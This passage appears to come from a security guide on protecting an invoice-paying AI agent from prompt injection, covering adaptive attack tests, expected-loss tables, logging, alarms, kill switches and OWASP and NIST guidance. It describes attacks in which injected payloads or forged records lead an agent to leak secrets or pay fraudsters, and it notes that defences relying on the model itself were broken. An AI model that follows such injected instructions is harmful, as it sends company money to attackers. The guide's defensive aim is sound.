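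Adaptive testing also makes the leak rate harder to estimate. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an automated attacker that revised its text over hundreds of rounds to make models reveal secrets. Only a filter in application code held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Dividing 3 by 15,000 gives 0.02%, but this is not a valid upper limit on the leak rate because each attack grew out of earlier ones. The attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, so the result is still good evidence for putting checks in code.

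Even if the attacks are independent, the limit applies only to attacks like those tested. If the testers never tried forged records, the failure of 10,000 injected instructions does not show how often forged records would work.

### From a failure rate to money

The expected annual loss is

*E* = *N* × *h* × *p* × *L*,

where *N* is the number of texts the agent reads in a year, *h* is the share that are hostile, *p* is the failure rate of the whole system and *L* is the loss from each success. Assume that the example agent reads 50,000 invoices, emails and payment references a year and that one in 500 is hostile. That makes 100 attacks. Assume too that every successful attacker takes as much as the rules allow.

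The table gives the highest expected loss consistent with a test that found no failures:

| Attacks in the test | $500 limit per invoice | $2,000 limit per invoice | $30,000, if one payload can use up the daily total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,475 | $5,900 | $88,500 |
| 790 | $189 | $756 | $11,340 |
| 10,000 | $15 | $60 | $900 |

A larger test, shown further down the table, narrows the range of failure rates the company has to consider but does not make the agent safer. Moving left in the table reduces the possible loss but adds review costs. If 80 of the company's 200 weekly invoices are between $500 and $2,000, and a clerk's review costs $5, a $500 limit costs $20,800 a year. It would reduce the expected loss by at most $4,425, even based on the smallest test.

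Moving out of the last column is much more worthwhile. If the company gives each invoice its own run and the payment tool accepts only one payment per run, a successful injection costs the company at most $2,000.

The share of hostile texts is a guess and would not stay constant. An attacker whose payload works will send it again, perhaps from several approved accounts, and could take up to $30,000 a day. If staff need three days to notice, the company could lose up to $90,000, slightly more than the table's highest expected loss for a year. In that case, the daily total and the speed of detection matter more than the failure rate.

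### What to log and watch

To detect such an attack quickly and trace it afterwards, the company should record:

- the versions of the model, chat template, tools and payment rules
- each text the agent read, the field it came from and who supplied it
- each tool call with its exact values, and the rule that allowed or refused it
- what the bank or the warehouse system then did
- each approval, with the clerk's name and a copy of the screen the clerk saw

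Srivastava and Paul found some fields especially useful. An identifier for each intended purchase distinguishes an accidental second payment from a second order, which can otherwise look identical. A record of the quoted price makes overcharging visible. In the production data they used, every payment had an agent identifier but only 0.47% had a session identifier, so an alarm that relied on sessions would have had almost no data to use.

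The agent should not be able to edit or delete the log. The log will contain payloads, so staff should not give it to another agent that can run commands.

The most useful alarm is probably a refused payment to an account that is not on file, because honest carriers rarely cause one. Other alarms include a rise in refusals for one carrier, a new address on several shipments, and a payment at an unusual hour. Each alarm will also flag some legitimate business, and the false alarms add up. Srivastava and Paul found that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of clean traffic, together sent 47% of it for review. For the freight company, that would be 94 of 200 invoices a week. They recommend setting one false-alarm limit for the whole system, and their own version flagged 6.5% of clean sessions, which would be 13 invoices a week.

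At that setting, the detectors did no better than chance on eight of 20 types of fraud. They caught only 3% of overcharging, because legitimate prices varied almost as much as inflated ones, but they flagged 99% of sessions in which an agent had accidentally paid twice. Srivastava and Paul wrote both the attacks and the detectors, and the median payment was $0.007, so detection rates may differ for freight. But a company with agreed rates should rely on its contracts to catch overcharging rather than on an alarm for unusual prices.

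Staff also need a switch that disables the payment and release tools without relying on the agent. They should test the switch and the alarms about once a month by planting a harmless payload in a live mailbox and timing the response.

### What OWASP asks for

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), one of two relevant OWASP lists, describes ten risks specific to agents. The first three are goal hijack, tool misuse, and abuse of identity and privileges. Several others match problems in the freight company's tests, including unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, and explanations that mislead a person into approving a harmful action.

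In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new edition of its list of risks for language-model applications, which drew on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. Excessive agency, meaning more access or freedom than an agent should have, is now third. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, advises companies to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to set enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do.

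The OWASP GenAI Security Project has also adopted a standard for such controls. According to its *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, companies must be able to see what an agent can access, what it did and why, and to control it while it runs. The standard defines points at which outside software can allow, deny or modify an agent's action, such as before a tool call or when the agent saves a memory, according to the launch announcement on Business Wire. The freight company's payment check already does this for one tool. A buyer could ask vendors whether their agents support the standard, but support alone would not show that the company's rules are right.

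### What NIST asks for

NIST has not yet published a finished set of security controls for companies that use agents. It plans separate sets for single agents and for groups of agents, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. (US agencies have written "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" since a presidential order of September 29, 2026, so the name covers ordinary agents too.) A draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), open for comments until December 18, classifies attacks and describes ways to limit them. It should help testers find types of attack they have missed. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas that still need work.

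The most practical advice comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary document by the US standards agency NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. It recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires, restricting its network connections to an allowlist where possible, and building a way to stop it quickly. It also recommends holding drills and having both people and AI systems test the controls before anyone relies on them. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

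Their definition of a control incident covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, so it leaves out cases where an agent pays a fraudster because of an injected payload. The freight company can adopt the controls as they stand, but its own incident plan should name prompt injection, so that a clerk who finds a forged invoice knows to report it and can have the payment tool switched off the same day.
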